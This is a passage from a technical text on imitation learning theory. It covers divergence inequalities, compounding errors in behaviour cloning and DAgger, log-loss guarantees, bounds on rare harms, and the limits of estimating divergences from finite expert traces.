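Most training methods lower a KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence, so the designer also needs inequalities that connect these to total variation (TV). With h² for the squared Hellinger distance, and KL in either direction:

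h² ≤ TV ≤ √(h²(2 − h²)), and 2h² ≤ KL.

The first inequality holds because √(pq) is at least the smaller of p and q. The second follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and the third from the convexity of −log. Foster and colleagues use the first two in a slightly looser form, TV² ≤ 2h² ≤ 2TV. Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ √(KL/2). Applying it to each distribution and the even mixture of the two gives TV ≤ √(2JS), where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

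| Distance between traces | Most reward the learner can lose | When the distance is 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | R × TV | 1% of R |
| KL, either direction | R × √(KL/2) | 7.1% of R |
| Squared Hellinger | R × √(h²(2 − h²)) | 14.1% of R |
| Jensen-Shannon | R × √(2JS) | 14.1% of R |

The last column can't be used to rank the distances, because each distance has a different value for the same pair of policies. For the overtaking learner, whose true worst-case loss is 0.60, the bounds are close together: 0.62 from squared Hellinger, 0.64 from forward KL, 0.65 from Jensen-Shannon and 0.72 from reverse KL. The square roots matter more when distances are small, because halving the guaranteed loss then requires reducing the KL divergence to a quarter of its value.

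A small total variation doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence. If a learner copies the expert except that it never does something the expert does in one trace in a thousand, total variation is 0.001 and forward KL is infinite. A very large forward KL therefore doesn't prove that the learner performs poorly.

It is also easy to apply these formulas to the distance per action instead of the distance for the whole trace. A forward KL of 0.00002 per action adds up to 0.02 over a trace of 1,000 steps, which permits a total variation of 0.1 and the loss of a tenth of R.

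### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In behaviour cloning, people often measure error one action at a time, in situations the expert reaches. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much this error can add to the total cost over H steps. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner's action differs from the expert's with average probability ε in those situations, the learner's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to εH².

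One factor of H comes from the number of steps on which the learner can make a mistake. Along the expert's route, it makes εH mistakes on average, so its probability of ever leaving that route is at most εH. The other factor arises because, once off the route, the learner is in situations that ε doesn't cover and may incur the full cost on every remaining step.

Suppose a car takes 1,000 steps and has a 0.0001 probability of steering onto the grass at each step on the tarmac. If it could return immediately, it would spend an average of 0.1 steps on the grass. If it can never return, it has a 9.5% chance of ending up there and spends about 48 steps there on average. Doubling the horizon raises that average to about 187 steps, nearly four times as many. For the original 1,000 steps, the full εH² is 100 steps. A learner reaches this if it has a 10% chance of steering onto the grass at the first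 step and makes no mistakes on the tarmac after that. Its average error per step is still 0.0001.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) also cites an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence one symbol at a time. During training the model receives the correct previous symbol, but in use it receives its own previous prediction. One mistake then makes every later prediction wrong until a second mistake reverses it. With the same ε and H as in the car example, the paper's formula gives about 47 wrong symbols, compared with 0.1 when the model always receives the correct previous symbol.

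The same paper introduced DAgger, which changes the situations on which error is measured. The first learner trains on the expert's traces, and each later one also trains on the expert's answers in situations that earlier learners reached. In early rounds the expert can take over for a random share of the steps, because a poor first learner may otherwise be mostly in situations that a better one would never reach. After the last round, the designer keeps the learner that does best on validation data.

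Ross and colleagues show that measuring error in the situations the learner reaches gives a better guarantee. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner disagrees with the expert with average probability ε in the situations the learner reaches, its extra cost is at most uεH. To prove this, they switch control from the learner to the expert one step later each time and add up the resulting changes in cost. If the expert can bring the car back from the grass in five steps, u is 5 and the guarantee in the example falls from 100 steps to 0.5.

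DAgger must also produce a learner with a low ε of this kind. In each round, it chooses the policy that best fits all past rounds. Under suitable conditions on the loss, this is a *no-regret* algorithm, meaning that its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. At least one round's learner must then do about as well as that average in the situations it encounters itself. The bound on cost requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH.

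DAgger's advantage depends on u. If even the expert cannot get the car out of the grass, u can be as large as H, and the bound is quadratic again. The two values of ε also measure error on different states. A learner that predicts the expert's actions well on clean laps may predict them badly in a gravel trap, so an ε of 0.0001 may be much harder to achieve in the DAgger calculation than in the cloning calculation.

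### Three kinds of moment

Swamy and colleagues derive both results, and a third, from moment matching. Their moments come from reward functions, which give the reward for a single step, and from *Q-functions*, which give the expected total reward from taking an action now and following some policy afterwards. A learner can match Q-functions either in situations the expert reaches or in situations it reaches itself.

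In each case, a discriminator searches for the function with the largest gap between expert and learner, and the learner tries to reduce that gap. Let ε be the largest remaining gap, averaged over steps and scaled to a common range. As before, u limits how much one mistake can reduce performance if the expert then takes over. The bounds below omit constant factors.

| What the learner matches | What training needs | Lost reward, at most about |
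| --- | --- | --- |
| Step rewards, over the learner's own traces | Recordings, and a track or accurate simulator | εH |
| Q-functions, in the expert's situations | Recordings only | εH² |
| Q-functions, in the learner's situations | A track or simulator, and an expert who answers queries | εuH |

Behaviour cloning belongs in the second row and DAgger in the third. GAIL solves a problem closely related to the first. For the first two rows, Swamy and colleagues give examples in which the loss is that large, so a better analysis of the same games couldn't improve the dependence on H.

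The same learner can have a much larger ε for matching step rewards than for cloning, so the table doesn't show that matching step rewards is H times better. In the CLIFF example, a learner that falls can never leave the bottom. Suppose it falls on the first step with probability 0.1 and the horizon is 1,000. Cloning compares actions in the expert's situations, where there is a gap of 0.1 on one step out of 1,000, so ε is 0.0001. Matching step rewards uses the learner's own traces, where it spends about a tenth of its time at the bottom, so ε is 0.1. Both bounds equal 100, since 0.0001 × 1,000² and 0.1 × 1,000 are the same.

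None of the three methods removes the difficulty of the cliff itself. Swamy and colleagues prove that, when the expert can't recover, an action error of κ in a single situation can cause a loss on the order of κH², whatever feedback the learner had in training. To keep the loss proportional to H, the learner must make mistakes less often as the horizon grows.

Matching step rewards can also be much harder. Swamy and colleagues describe a tree in which every action leads to a new situation, so the learner may have to search over whole sequences of actions. Even with three actions and twenty steps, there are billions of sequences. Matching Q-functions in a fixed set of situations requires only twenty separate choices among three actions, or 60 options in total.

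### Log loss over whole traces

The quadratic bound made behaviour cloning look unsuitable for long tasks. Foster and colleagues reach a different conclusion through a three-step argument that treats the whole trace as the unit of error.

The log loss summed over a trace measures how probable the learner makes that trace, because the environment's probabilities are the same for every policy. So the policy with the lowest total log loss is the maximum likelihood estimate, the policy that makes the recorded traces most probable.

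Second, maximum likelihood is unlikely to choose a policy whose traces differ much from the expert's. Suppose a policy has squared Hellinger distance h² from the expert. On a trace drawn from the expert, the average of √(q(τ)/p(τ)) is exactly 1 − h². Over n independent traces, the average of the product of these terms is (1 − h²)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nh²). This also limits the probability that the policy makes the recorded traces at least as probable as the expert does. If there are |Π| policies to choose from, the probability that any policy with a distance of at least h² passes this test is at most |Π|e^(−nh²). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ gives

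h² ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of traces appears in this formula but the number of steps per trace does not.

Third, if the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, a small h² gives a better reward bound than the one in the table above, because the new bound has no square root. The learner can lose reward only by departing from the expert's choice somewhere in the trace. Let w be the product of the probabilities that the learner gives to the expert's actions along an expert trace. Averaged over expert traces, w is the probability that the learner never departs, and √w is 1 − h². Since 1 − w is never more than 2(1 − √w), the probability of departing is at most 2h², and the lost reward is at most 2Rh².

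Together, these steps show that the lost reward is at most 2R log(|Π|/δ)/n. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's theorem, which assumes a given error per action, so longer traces allow more chances of a mistake. Foster and colleagues instead assume a given number of complete traces, and longer traces also contain more recorded actions to learn from.

The bound is independent of the horizon H only if R and |Π| are too. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, R equals H and the bound grows linearly with H. If the learner has a separate rule for each step, with k possible rules, there are k^H policies and log|Π| also grows with H. A network that uses the same weights at every step avoids this growth in log|Π|. The theorem also assumes that the traces are independent and that the expert's policy is among those available to the learner, which often fails in practice.

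For an expert who acts at random, the bound again depends on the square root of h². When h² is 0.0001, a learner copying a deterministic expert can lose at most 0.02% of R, while the general bound allows about 1.4%. Losses can actually be larger when the expert is random. Suppose the expert goes left or right with equal probability and only left earns a reward of 1. A learner that goes left 49% of the time has an h² of only about 0.00005, but it loses 0.01 in expected reward.

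Foster and colleagues' theorem for this case is more precise than the general bound because its square-root term depends on how much the expert's random choices affect its expected reward. If the expert chooses at random among equally good actions, such as overtaking on the left or the right, the term vanishes and the faster rate returns. The term remains if the expert is a person who sometimes makes mistakes that lower the expected reward.

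They also tested the prediction on control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and on Atari games. They varied the length of the traces and measured how much reward the cloned policy lost. As the traces got longer, the lost reward did not grow as much as the quadratic bound allows. These results suggest that quadratic growth is not typical, although they can't rule it out for tasks where a single early mistake can't be undone.

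### Harm that the expert almost never causes

A true bound on average reward can be of little use when the main concern is a rare disaster. Suppose ordinary traces have rewards between 0 and 1, but a disaster has a reward of −1,000,000. R is then about a million, and a total variation of 0.001 permits an average loss of 1,000. A direct bound on how often the learner could cause the disaster is more informative.

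Suppose the expert causes harm in one trace in a million, so p = 0.000001, and let q be the learner's probability of causing harm. Grouping traces into "harm" and "no harm" can't increase any of the divergences, so the divergence between the two-outcome distributions must also be within the bound. The largest q that satisfies this is the highest probability of harm the bound permits.

| Bound on the whole trace | Largest permitted probability of harm | Multiple of the expert's rate |
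| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum ratio 2 | 0.0002% | 2 |
| Total variation 0.001 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| Reverse KL 0.01 nats | 0.16% | about 1,600 |
| Forward KL 0.01 nats | 1.0% | about 10,000 |
| Squared Hellinger 0.01 | 2.0% | about 20,000 |

Under total variation, q can be as large as p + 0.001. Under forward KL, nearly all the penalty comes from shifting probability from ordinary traces to harmful ones, and it equals −log(1 − q), or about q. The expert's own rate of harm hardly matters, and the limit on q would still be about 1% if the expert never caused harm.

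Reverse KL depends on the expert's rate only logarithmically, through q log(q/p). When q is 0.00157, q/p is 1,570 and its logarithm is 7.36, so the term is 0.0116. The slightly lower probability of harmless traces subtracts 0.0016, leaving a reverse KL of 0.01. If the expert caused the disaster a million times less often, in one trace in a trillion, the permitted rate would fall only from 0.16% to 0.05%. A finite reverse KL rules out the harm only when the expert's probability of causing it is exactly zero.

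These figures are upper limits. A learner reaches them by using all of its permitted difference from the expert on the disaster and copying everything else perfectly, which there may be no reason to expect from ordinary training errors. The guarantee is still weak in all four cases. To guarantee at most twice the expert's disaster rate, the bound would have to be about 0.000001 for total variation. For KL, it would have to be about 0.0000004 nats in the reverse direction and 0.0000003 nats in the forward direction, so the direction hardly matters at that scale.

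The maximum ratio, by contrast, limits the learner's probability of every event to a multiple of the expert's, however rare the event. The limit must apply to the whole trace, though. If the learner may double the expert's probability for each action, the limit after twenty steps is 2²⁰, slightly more than a million, so a harm with a one-in-a-million chance under the expert could be certain under the learner. To keep the ratio at 2 over 1,000 steps with an equal limit on each action, no action could exceed the expert's probability by more than about 0.07%. A maximum is also much harder to estimate from recordings than an average.

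### How bad the worst traces can be

Distances between footprints also don't capture whether bad steps are spread across many traces or concentrated in a few, which matters for risk. Suppose two drivers each take a hundred identical bends per trace, and braking late on a bend has a cost of 1. One driver brakes late on the first bend of every trace. The other brakes late on all hundred bends in one trace in a hundred and never in the rest. Both brake late on 1% of bends, so their footprints are identical and their average cost per trace is 1. But in the worst 1% of traces, the first driver's cost is 1 and the second's is 100.

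*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) measures this by averaging over the worst share α of traces. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove that footprints within a Wasserstein distance δ of each other can have CVaRs that differ by at least δ/α. Their footprints are discounted sums over the steps of a trace.

The problem remains when we compare whole traces. If the Wasserstein distance between two drivers' lap times is one second, the entire difference may lie in the slowest 5% of laps, which would then be twenty seconds slower on average. Likewise, a total variation distance of 0.001 allows one in a thousand of the learner's traces to be disastrous even if none of the expert's are.

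Lacotte and colleagues also trained learners to balance a pole on a cart, with random noise in the force of the pushes. The expert's average reward was 333 overall and 294 in its worst 30% of runs. GAIL's learners averaged 296 overall but only 109 in their worst 30%. A version of GAIL based on Wasserstein distance averaged 275 overall and 30 in the worst 30%. Adding CVaR to standard GAIL, which is based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, raised its averages to 319 and 208. A learner whose overall average is close to the expert's can therefore do much worse than the expert in its worst runs, but this doesn't always happen. In two simulated walking and hopping tasks, GAIL's shortfall in the worst 30% of runs was about the same as its average shortfall.

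*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) notes that matching the expert's average reward doesn't guarantee matching its attitude to risk. It considers a loss that adds the gap in conditional value at risk (CVaR) to the gap in average reward, using the reward function that makes the total largest. It also lets the learner's actions depend on earlier events in the episode. A policy that depends only on the current situation and step can match how often the expert encounters each situation and takes each action there at every step, but matching how the expert's good and bad steps combine within an episode may require memory.

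## Theorems on what finite expert traces can show

The guarantees in the previous section all assume that the distance between expert and learner is known. A designer usually has n recorded traces instead. The designer must use them both to find a learner close to the expert and to measure how close it is, and success at one task doesn't imply success at the other.

Suppose an expert follows one of 1,000 known driving rules. Foster and colleagues' bound implies that maximum likelihood on 1,000 expert traces will, with 95% probability, find a rule within a squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 of the expert's. The bound holds only if the expert's rule is on the list. If it isn't, maximum likelihood still picks a rule from the list, and the designer can only discover that it's a poor copy by measuring its distance from the expert's rule without assuming that the expert's rule is listed.

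Finding a learner close to the expert also gets harder when closeness is measured by forward KL. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) shows that any method that learns a distribution over K outcomes from n samples, with failure probability δ, has error at least of order ln(K) ln(1/δ)/n. Here ln(1/δ) multiplies ln K, whereas in Foster and colleagues' Hellinger bound it is only added to another term. The difficulty comes from outcomes missing from the samples, because a learner can easily give them too little probability.

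### Behaviour missing from the traces

If an expert does something in one trace in a thousand, 1,000 independent traces will contain no example of it with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the rate is r, the chance of seeing no example in n traces is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when r is 3/n. So 1,000 traces without an example only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million traces without an example.

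The designer can often run the learner millions of times in a simulator, but can't do this with a human expert. If the learner does something in 0.1% of its runs and the recordings contain no example of it, the designer can't tell whether the expert also does it occasionally or never does it.

Behaviour missing from the traces also distorts the measured loss. Suppose the expert does something one time in a thousand, and the learner gives it a probability of e^(−50). This adds 0.05 nats to the true log loss, but nothing to the measured loss if the behaviour never appears in the traces.

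The problem is larger when an expert has many rare behaviours. Suppose the expert and the learner both choose at random among the same 1,000 routes, so the learner is a perfect copy. About 368 of the routes won't appear in 1,000 expert traces. If the designer compares the recorded frequencies with the learner's probabilities, total variation will be about 0.37 instead of zero. Even with 100,000 traces, it will be about 0.04.

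### What the log loss leaves unknown

For any action a, log[1/q(a)] equals log[p(a)/q(a)] + log[1/p(a)], where p is the expert's probability and q the learner's. Averaging over the expert's actions gives

Σ p(a) log[1/q(a)] = Σ p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)] + Σ p(a) log[1/p(a)].

The left side is the expected log loss. The right side is the sum of forward KL and the expert's *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable the expert is. In the overtaking example, the log loss is 1.761 nats, of which 0.818 is forward KL and 0.943 is entropy.

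The entropy doesn't depend on the learner, so it cancels when we compare two learners. Suppose another learner steers left, straight and right with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Its log loss is 0.986, so its forward KL is 0.776 nats lower than the original learner's. The designer can estimate this difference from the recordings alone, but not the forward KL of either learner.

The comparison shows that the original learner's forward KL is at least 0.776, because forward KL can't be negative. Finding a better model can therefore prove that a learner is far from the expert, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the learner is close.

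*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) shows that the log loss itself is fairly easy to estimate. If the learner never gives an outcome a probability below e^(−F), the loss measured over n encounters is within F√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true loss with probability 1 − δ. For a learner that gives every action at least 1%, 1,000 encounters are enough to estimate the loss to within 0.2 nats with 95% confidence. The number of possible outcomes doesn't appear in the formula.

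To convert the log loss into a distance, the designer needs to know the expert's entropy. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the entropy is zero and the log loss equals forward KL. Otherwise, with discrete actions, the log loss is only an upper bound on forward KL.

A designer could tighten this limit by proving that the expert's entropy is high, but McAllester and Stratos show that the number of samples restricts how high an entropy can be proved. They consider methods that use how often outcomes repeat and assume nothing about the distribution. With n samples and a chosen k, such a method has only about a 1/k chance of guaranteeing an entropy above ln(2kn²). For 1,000 samples and a 1% chance, that threshold is about 19 nats. If a person's written answers have an entropy of 200 nats, a perfect copy has a log loss of 200, and the designer can't rule out a forward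 KL of 181.

The proof constructs a new distribution by keeping the kn² most probable answers and spreading the remaining probability evenly over another kn² answers. The new distribution has an entropy of at most ln(2kn²). Under both distributions, a sample of n answers is very unlikely to contain any of the rarer answers twice, so the patterns of repeats look the same.

A similar problem affects single actions when no situation occurs twice, as with camera images. Suppose one driver flips a coin to decide whether to overtake on the left or the right, and another follows a fixed, very intricate rule. Their recordings may look alike. A learner that gives each side a probability of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.693 nats per decision in both cases, but its forward KL is zero from the coin-flipper and 0.693 nats from the other driver. McAllester and Stratos similarly point out that a guaranteed lower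 bound on entropy would prove that no model, however intelligent, could predict much better.

### Why reverse KL needs the expert's probabilities

Reverse KL is Σ q(a) log[1/p(a)] minus the learner's entropy. The designer can find the entropy by running the learner, but the first term requires the expert's probability for whatever the learner does. Suppose a behaviour appears in 1% of the learner's traces and in none of 1,000 expert traces. It adds about 0.02 nats to reverse KL if the expert's probability is 0.001, but makes reverse KL infinite if that probability is zero.

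McAllester and Stratos prove a limit for the case where the designer knows one distribution and has n samples from the other. No method can reliably guarantee that the KL divergence from the known distribution to the sampled one is above ln n. In imitation, the known distribution is the learner's, so the theorem applies to reverse KL. With 1,000 expert traces, the limit is 6.9 nats, even for a learner that only does things the expert never would.

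To see why, we can compare the real expert with an imagined one who behaves the same way, except that each trace has a 1/n chance of coming from the learner instead. The learner's probability of any trace is at most n times the imagined expert's, so the reverse KL between them is at most ln n. But about 37% of the time, n recordings of the imagined expert contain none of the learner's traces and look just like recordings of the real expert. So a method that often gave a figure above ln n for the real expert would be wrong too often about the imagined one.

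The designer also cannot guarantee that reverse KL is small if the learner sometimes does something that the expert does extremely rarely. If the expert does it in one trace in 100,000, there is a 99% chance that 1,000 traces contain no example. Those traces could equally have come from an expert who never does it, for whom reverse KL is infinite. For the same reason, the designer cannot guarantee an upper limit on the maximum ratio.

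These limits do not apply if the designer can look up the expert's probability for any action, as with a teacher language model. The designer can then run the learner and average log[q(a)/p(a)] over its actions. In the overtaking example, this log ratio is −0.92, 1.95 or −1.39, depending on the action, and its average over 1,000 encounters estimates the true value of 1.04 with a standard error of about 0.04.

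To estimate total variation, the designer can sample actions from the learner and average the larger of 0 and 1 − p(a)/q(a). Each value lies between 0 and 1, so the number of samples needed doesn't depend on how many outcomes are possible. *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (2014) proves results of this kind for samples combined with probability queries. According to *On Distribution Testing in the Conditional Sampling Model* (2020), about 1/ε² conditional sampling queries are enough to estimate the distance from a known distribution to within ε.

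Rare events can still make an estimate badly wrong. If the learner does something disastrous in one run in 10,000 and the expert never does, reverse KL is infinite. But 1,000 runs of the learner have about a 90% chance of including no disaster, and the estimate is then finite. Missing the disaster changes the total variation estimate by only 0.0001.

### Estimating distances by counting outcomes

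Without the expert's probabilities, the designer can compare how often each outcome occurs. *Minimax Estimation of the L_1 Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) shows that plugging the observed frequencies into the formula for total variation gives a worst-case error of order √(K/n) for K outcomes and n samples. The best possible method reduces this to √(K/(n ln n)). Knowing the learner's probabilities exactly doesn't improve this worst-case rate.

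The number of traces must therefore be well above K/ln K. *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning* (2020) gives the same K/ln K rate for deciding whether two distributions are close or far apart. With three actions and twenty steps, K is about 3.5 billion and K/ln K is about 160 million. These are worst-case figures. A designer who knows that the twenty decisions are independent can estimate each one separately from far fewer traces.

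Han, Jiao and Weissman (2016) prove in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* that the worst-case error in estimating KL is infinite for any number of samples, even with only two outcomes. A tiny change in a probability near zero can make a small KL huge while hardly affecting the samples.

The error becomes finite if the designer can assume a limit u on the probability ratio inside the logarithm. For forward KL, the designer then needs more than about K/ln K expert traces and u times as many learner traces. For reverse KL, the larger number of traces must come from the expert and the smaller from the learner. Forward KL is the more practical choice because the designer can usually produce learner traces easily. Squared Hellinger distance requires more than about K/ln K traces from each policy, without assuming a limit on the ratio.

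Counting doesn't work for continuous actions such as exact steering angles, because a finite set of recorded angles has probability 1 in the recordings but probability 0 under any continuous policy. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) points out that the total variation between a sample and a continuous distribution is therefore always at its maximum, which is 1 on the scale used here. This is true for any sample size, even if the sample came from that distribution.

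No estimator can solve this for all continuous distributions. Jiao and colleagues cite a theorem about estimating the lowest error rate a judge can achieve when telling two distributions apart. For any estimator and any sample size, some pair of distributions makes the estimate wrong by nearly 1/4 or more on average. That corresponds to an error of nearly 1/2 in total variation, so in the worst case the estimator does essentially no better than always answering 0.5. To do better, the designer has to assume something about the distributions, such as that their probabilities change smoothly.

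### Estimating a divergence with a discriminator

A discriminator lets the designer estimate a lower bound on an f-divergence without counting outcomes. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) derives the bound from the fact that a convex function never falls below any of its tangent lines:

f(k) ≥ f(u) + (k − u)f′(u).

Replace k with the true ratio p(a)/q(a), and u with a guess u(a) at that ratio. Multiplying by q(a) and summing over actions gives

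D(p, q) ≥ Σ p(a)f′(u(a)) − Σ q(a)[u(a)f′(u(a)) − f(u(a))].

The right side contains one average over expert behaviour and one over learner behaviour, and the designer can estimate both from traces. The discriminator supplies the guesses, and training adjusts them to maximize the right side. For a strictly convex f, the right side equals the true divergence only if every guess is correct. *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation* (2020) derives an equivalent bound for imitation learning.

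For forward KL, the right side is 1 + Σ p(a) log u(a) − Σ q(a)u(a). In the overtaking example, the correct ratios for left, straight and right, which are 2.5, 1/7 and 4, give the true value of 0.818. A discriminator that can't distinguish left from right gives at most 0.794, using a ratio of 3 for both. If it can only distinguish left from the other two actions, the maximum is 0.223.

The gap matters more when the learner trains against the discriminator. A learner that steers left half the time and otherwise stays behind the slower car would reduce the left-only discriminator's estimate to zero. But its forward KL would be infinite, because it never overtakes on the right and the expert does so 40% of the time. This is another case of extremal Goodhart, like the discriminator that could evaluate grammar but not content.

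For Jensen-Shannon divergence, the bound is log 2 minus the discriminator's average log loss on equal numbers of expert and learner examples. A discriminator that always answers 50% has a loss of log 2. If GAIL's discriminator does no better, the learner may be imitating the expert well, or the discriminator may be poor.

*Tighter Variational Representations of f-Divergences via Restriction to Probability Measures* (2012) uses the fact that probabilities add up to 1 to get tighter bounds from the same discriminator. For forward KL, the bound is Σ p(a) log u(a) − log Σ q(a)u(a). If every guess in the overtaking example is twice the correct ratio, the earlier formula gives 0.511, while this one still gives 0.818.

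McAllester and Stratos tested several such methods on mutual information, which measures how strongly two variables depend on each other and is itself a KL divergence. The variables had 128 dimensions each, and every training step used 128 samples. When the true value was 106.3 nats, six estimators based on lower bounds gave values from 4.9 to 62.0. Subtracting one fitted model's log loss from another's gave 104.2, although this estimate isn't guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound. The test favoured this method because the data and the fitted models both followed bell curves, but replacing the bell curves with another distribution hardly changed the result.

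A very flexible discriminator can instead make the estimate too high, because it can memorise the recorded traces and separate them from the learner's almost perfectly, even if the learner copies the expert exactly. Testing the discriminator on traces it hasn't trained on removes this bias, but uses up scarce expert traces.

Another solution is to restrict which discriminators are allowed. *The Inductive Bias of Restricted f-GANs* (2018) gives as a reason that this needs fewer samples, and calls the result a restricted f-divergence. *Variational Wasserstein gradient flow* (2021) bounds the gap between the restricted and true divergences by how well the allowed discriminators can approximate any other discriminator. The proof needs a strong form of convexity that KL may not satisfy.

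### Accuracy and blind spots

Total variation, Wasserstein distance and moment matching can each be written as the largest gap between the expert's and the learner's average value of any function in a chosen set. A larger set can reveal more differences between the two policies, but it also contains more functions that fit the noise in a finite sample.

The set of functions that defines Wasserstein distance is small enough that estimates converge even for continuous actions, but slowly. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that for n samples from a bounded, convex, d-dimensional region, the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n when d is 1 and n^(−1/d) when d is more than 2. If a trace consists of twenty steering angles, d is 20, and halving an error of order n^(−1/20) takes about a million times as many traces. In many dimensions, even a large sample leaves most of the space empty, so a new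 trace from the same expert may be far from every recorded one.

In *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019) prove that without special structure, no other estimator has a much better rate in high dimensions. A better estimator exists if the two distributions differ only in a few directions. However, they conjecture that finding these directions takes too much computation, so any computationally efficient method would still converge slowly.

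Sriperumbudur and colleagues also study *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares averages using a kernel, a function that scores how similar two outcomes are. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity between two expert outcomes, plus the average similarity between two learner outcomes, minus twice the average similarity between an expert outcome and a learner outcome. With a bounded kernel, the error in estimating the discrepancy from n samples shrinks as 1/√n in any number of dimensions.

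This doesn't guarantee that the distance is useful. One of their examples compares two bell curves whose centres are 1 apart in every dimension. In one dimension, their formula gives a discrepancy of 0.29, and total variation is 0.28. In twenty dimensions, total variation rises to 0.89, but the discrepancy falls to 0.0004 because the kernel treats nearly all pairs of points as completely dissimilar. With 1,000 traces, 1/√n is about 0.03, far larger than that discrepancy. A kernel that treats more distant points as similar would work better here.

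Matching a fixed list of averages is easier still. If the designer lists 100 features with values between 0 and 1 and records 1,000 expert traces, all 100 recorded averages are within 0.065 of the true ones with 95% probability. The designer learns nothing from these averages about differences between policies that leave them unchanged.

| Distance | What n expert traces allow in the worst case |
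| --- | --- |
| Difference in forward KL between two learners | Error of order 1/√n, if neither gives tiny probabilities |
| Forward KL | Needs more than about K/ln K traces, and a limit on the ratio |
| Reverse KL | Needs more than about uK/ln K traces |
| Total variation, discrete outcomes | Needs more than about K/ln K traces |
| Total variation, continuous outcomes | No useful estimate without further assumptions |
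| Squared Hellinger distance, discrete outcomes | Needs more than about K/ln K traces |
| Wasserstein distance, d above 2 | Error of order n^(−1/d) |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Error of order 1/√n |
| Averages of m listed features | Error of order √(ln(m)/n) |

### How much reward any method can lose

In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) ask how much reward a learner with n traces must lose in the worst case, whatever its training method. They don't fix a distance in advance. Their tasks have S situations, H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and the expert may follow a different rule at each step. The limits below assume an expert who always takes the same action in a given situation at a given step. They describe the lost reward averaged over possible sets of traces, and omit constant factors.

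| What the learner has | Loss that some method can guarantee | Loss that no method can avoid in the worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n recordings | SH²/n | SH²/n |
| n runs in which it can query the expert | SH²/n | SH²/n |
| n recordings and exact knowledge of how the environment responds | The smaller of H√(S/n) and SH^(3/2)/n | SH/n |

With 1,000 situations, 100 steps and a million recordings, the first two limits are each a loss of 10 out of a possible reward of 100. If the learner knows how the environment responds, the guaranteed upper limit on the loss falls to 1 and the unavoidable loss to 0.1.

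Behaviour cloning achieves the limit in the top row. It copies the expert in every situation it has seen at that step, so it can only make mistakes in the others. A situation with probability x is missing from n traces with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, so its expected contribution to mistakes is at most x(1 − x)ⁿ. This is never more than about 1/n, so the total over S situations is at most about S/n. Ross and Bagnell's theorem then multiplies this error rate by H².

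To show that no method can do better, Rajaraman and colleagues construct a task with many situations that each have a probability of about 1/n. The recordings miss more than a third of these, so the learner has to guess what the expert would do there. A wrong guess leads to a situation that has no reward and that the learner can't leave.

Querying the expert doesn't help in this task. If the learner departs from the expert's advice, it gets stuck and learns nothing more from that run. If it follows the advice, it only produces another expert trace. So DAgger can't beat behaviour cloning in the worst case, although it can do much better when mistakes are easy to correct.

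This H² result is consistent with Foster and colleagues' bound. When the learner can have a separate rule for every situation and step, as it can here, their bound also grows as SH²/n, apart from a factor for the number of actions.

Knowing how the environment responds helps because the learner can work out where each action would lead, even in situations missing from the recordings. Rajaraman and colleagues' method, MIMIC-MD, splits the traces in half and copies the expert in every situation that appears in the first half. It uses the second half to estimate how often the expert takes each action in each situation after passing through one that the first half doesn't contain. It then chooses actions for those unfamiliar situations so that the learner's frequencies match the estimates as closely as possible. Minimizing log loss can't determine these actions, because every policy that copies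 the expert in the recorded situations has the same loss.

For an expert who acts at random, behaviour cloning with log loss can still guarantee a loss of order SH² ln(n)/n, even though total variation between action probabilities shrinks only as √(A/n) in the worst case, where A is the number of actions, even with a single situation. This is possible because errors in the copied frequencies cancel on average. Suppose an expert goes left half the time, and the learner copies the frequency in 100 recordings. The learner will typically be off by about five percentage points, but it is as likely to go left too often as too rarely, so its expected loss is zero. However, a designer has only one set of recordings, and the learner trained on it may do worse than the expert.

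## Theorems for limited learners, noisy experts and continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' guarantee for log loss need not weaken as traces get longer, but it assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and that the expert behaves as the designer wants. The first assumption fails when a small student learns from a large teacher, and the second fails when the expert makes mistakes. Exact steering angles cause a different problem, because a learner that is always off by a millionth of a degree never takes the same action as the expert.

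### When no available policy equals the expert's

If an exact copy isn't available, the designer can at best hope for a learner nearly as close to the expert as the closest available policy. Rohatgi and colleagues measure how near a training method gets to this with an *approximation factor*, C. A method has factor C if

h²(learner, expert) ≤ C × (the smallest h² of any available policy) + an error that vanishes as traces accumulate,

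where h² is the squared Hellinger distance between whole traces. A factor of 1 would be ideal. For log loss, they prove that C can grow in proportion to the horizon H, and that it has no limit at all if the available policies can give the expert's actions probabilities arbitrarily close to zero.

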